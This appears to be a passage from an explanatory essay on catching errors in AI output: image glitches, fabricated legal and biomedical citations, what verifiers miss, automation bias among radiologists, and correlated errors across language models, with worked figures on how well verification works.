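where S, D and I are the numbers of letters one would have to substitute, delete and insert to correct the text, and N is the number of letters it should have. "WAEK BRIDGE" needs two substitutions among ten letters, for an error rate of 20%. However, software that uses the surrounding letters to guess a word may read "WAEK" as "WEAK" and report no error at all.

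Some systems use a verifier during generation to inspect a picture, then revise it or choose a different attempt. *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that judges whether an unfinished picture is clear enough to assess, drops unpromising attempts and picks the best of the finished ones. Together, the verifier and further training of the generator, Show-o, raised its GenEval score from 53% to 77%. GenEval uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the requested objects in the requested numbers, colours and positions.

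The detector also makes mistakes. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that GenEval's results had drifted from people's judgments by as much as 17.7 percentage points for newer generators. GenEval agreed well with people when it first appeared, so the error is probably smaller for Show-o, an older system. Still, people wouldn't necessarily judge a 24-point gain on GenEval to be that large.

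Verifiers can do much worse when a picture contains something unusual, which is when they are needed. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave leading models altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas-like logo with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count. The models were right 17% of the time on average, and their wrong answers were typically the usual number. Telling them to double-check improved accuracy by about two percentage points. Current models may well do better, but it is worth testing one on pictures of six-fingered hands before relying on it to find them.

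### A thousand outputs

Whether a verifier is worth using depends on how accurate it is and how common errors are. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 10% are wrong. The verifier catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Rejected | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

In general, if e is the original error rate, c the share of errors caught and f the share of good outputs rejected, the error rate among accepted outputs is

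e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

which is 20/875 here, or about 2.3%. That is less than a quarter of the original rate. The price is 45 good outputs in the reject pile, where 64% of the contents are really wrong.

A reviewer who examines only the 125 rejected outputs can restore the 45 that were wrongly rejected, but will miss the 20 errors among the 875 accepted outputs. Finding those errors would require someone to review all 875, which may be worth doing for court filings but hardly for low-stakes uses such as birthday cards.

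The same verifier can become less useful as the generator improves. If only 1% of the generator's outputs are wrong, the verifier catches eight errors and rejects about 50 good outputs. Only about one in seven of its rejections is then correct, and reviewers may start to ignore them.

Many systems generate another output when the verifier rejects one. Suppose they repeat this until the verifier has accepted an output for all 1,000 prompts. If each attempt has the same independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 23 of the final outputs will be wrong. But if the generator always fails on the same 100 prompts, and the verifier judges each attempt independently, it will eventually accept a wrong output for all 100.

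Extra fingers seem closer to the first case, since a generator can draw a hand badly once and correctly the next time. The arches of Mill Bridge may be closer to the second, since a generator that wasn't trained on images of the bridge can keep drawing it with three arches. Repeated attempts don't help unless the generator is also given a photograph.

### Seeing the hand and looking up the citation

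Almost anyone who notices a six-fingered hand can recognize it as an error without looking anything up, though it is easier to miss in a crowd than in a portrait. An invented legal precedent is harder to recognize because its wording, page number and court can all look right. Charlotin told The Straits Times that no lawyer knows every past case, so the only way to tell whether a citation is real is to check it.

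An inaccurate picture of a real bridge is more like a false citation, because a reviewer needs to check it against a photograph, a map or the knowledge of someone who lives nearby.

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) asked more than 12,500 people to judge whether images were real or AI-generated. Across about 287,000 judgments, participants were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and had particular trouble with natural and urban landscapes.

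That pattern fits the difference between errors in a hand and errors in a bridge, since everyone knows what people look like but few know a particular street. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants judged where a picture came from, not whether it contained an error, and a generated landscape may not contain any. People may also simply pay more attention to faces.

With text, readers rely on the explanation that comes with an answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations' wording to reflect the model's confidence, people's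 estimates improved.

Even experts can miss fabricated citations in their own field. Topaz, who led the audit of biomedical references, told CBS News that an AI tool had inserted a false citation into one of his own papers (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). The citation passed through several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it. Peer reviewers read for the argument and rarely look up every reference, a task a program can do better.

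### Invented citations in court

By 23 November 2026, Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. They include false quotations and misrepresented precedents as well as invented citations, so the number with citations to nonexistent cases is lower. More than half of the cases date from 2026, but the quarterly numbers fell during the year:

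| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports a retest of 20 models in which the newest ones hardly ever cited nonexistent academic sources. This gives some support to Charlotin's explanation, although the analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review. Lawyers may also have become more careful. The court figures don't show how much each factor contributed, because the database excludes citations removed before filing.

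Many cases go uncounted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that some hallucinations go unnoticed, that courts don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. That may be right for the courts as a whole, but we can't use the database to calculate how often AI-assisted filings contain errors without knowing how many such filings there are.

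Checking every citation is sound advice, but it requires access to the documents, which some people may lack. The lawyers in the New York case said their research subscription gave them limited access to federal precedents. LawDistrict found that 60% of the US cases involved people without a lawyer, who may have no subscription at all.

### When reviewers trust the machine

Adding a human reviewer after a verifier helps only if the reviewer doesn't simply adopt its verdict. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. The radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which they had deliberately made wrong.

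| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating on more than half of the scans where the suggestion was wrong. The gaps don't measure harm alone, because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, which may have helped, rather than with unaided reading. Still, very experienced radiologists working alone would probably have been right on at least half of those scans.

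A language model's explanations can mislead people who are checking facts. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared such explanations with passages from a search engine. Its 80 participants were about equally accurate with either and worked faster with the explanations. But they relied too much on explanations that were wrong, and showing them both aids together was no better than showing the passages alone.

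A reviewer of the 875 accepted outputs might do better if they weren't marked as accepted. An editor could ask for the reviewer's verdict before revealing the verifier's. Adding a few known errors to the batch would show how many the reviewer catches, which is more informative than asking whether someone has reviewed it.

### Dividing the work

Automatic checks and human reviewers should divide the work differently depending on what causes the errors.

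| Cause of the error | Work for the machine | Work for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence about the subject | Look up citations and find reference pictures | Decide whether the source is the right one and supports the output |
| Facts that are rare in the data, or lost in compression | Pick out claims about obscure people and places | Look those claims up first |
| Grading that rewards guessing | Let the model decline, and penalize wrong answers | Take over the questions it declines |
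| Local drawing of images | Count fingers, read lettering and redraw | Look over the finished picture |
| No adequate world model | Apply explicit rules, such as the size of a chessboard | Look for impossible situations that no rule covers |

These causes can overlap, and the reviewer often won't know which one produced an error, so it is probably easier to sort outputs by what it takes to check them. A program can search for every citation in a legal brief, but a lawyer still has to read the opinions it finds. In a generated picture of a real bridge, a reviewer can check a person's hand just by looking at it, but needs a reference to check the bridge's arches.

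There are some errors that neither automatic checks nor human reviewers can catch. For example, neither a program nor a radiologist can identify false detail in a reconstructed MRI scan if it is anatomically plausible and fits every measurement.

Adding a second verifier helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the first verifier missed 20 errors. A second that also catches 80% of errors would find 16 of those 20 if its mistakes were independent of the first's, but none if it missed the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If there were three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. Larger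 and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

Shared training data is a likely reason that verifiers miss generators' errors, since developers train both on much of the same web. If enough websites give the wrong birthday for someone, both models may learn it. If photographs of a double-track viaduct are wrongly captioned "Glenfinnan", which has a single track, a generator may draw two tracks and a verifier trained on the same captions may accept them. Where the data lack the right answer, both models may default to the most common one.

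A generator and a verifier can also fail on the same image for different reasons. The generator may draw a sixth finger because it coordinates distant parts of the picture badly, and a vision-language model may then report five because hands nearly always have five. A program that marks each fingertip separately is less affected by the usual number. For the viaduct, switching to a different program isn't enough if the new one still relies on the same captions. The verifier needs evidence from outside the shared data, such as the railway's own track plan or a photograph that somebody has checked against the bridge.
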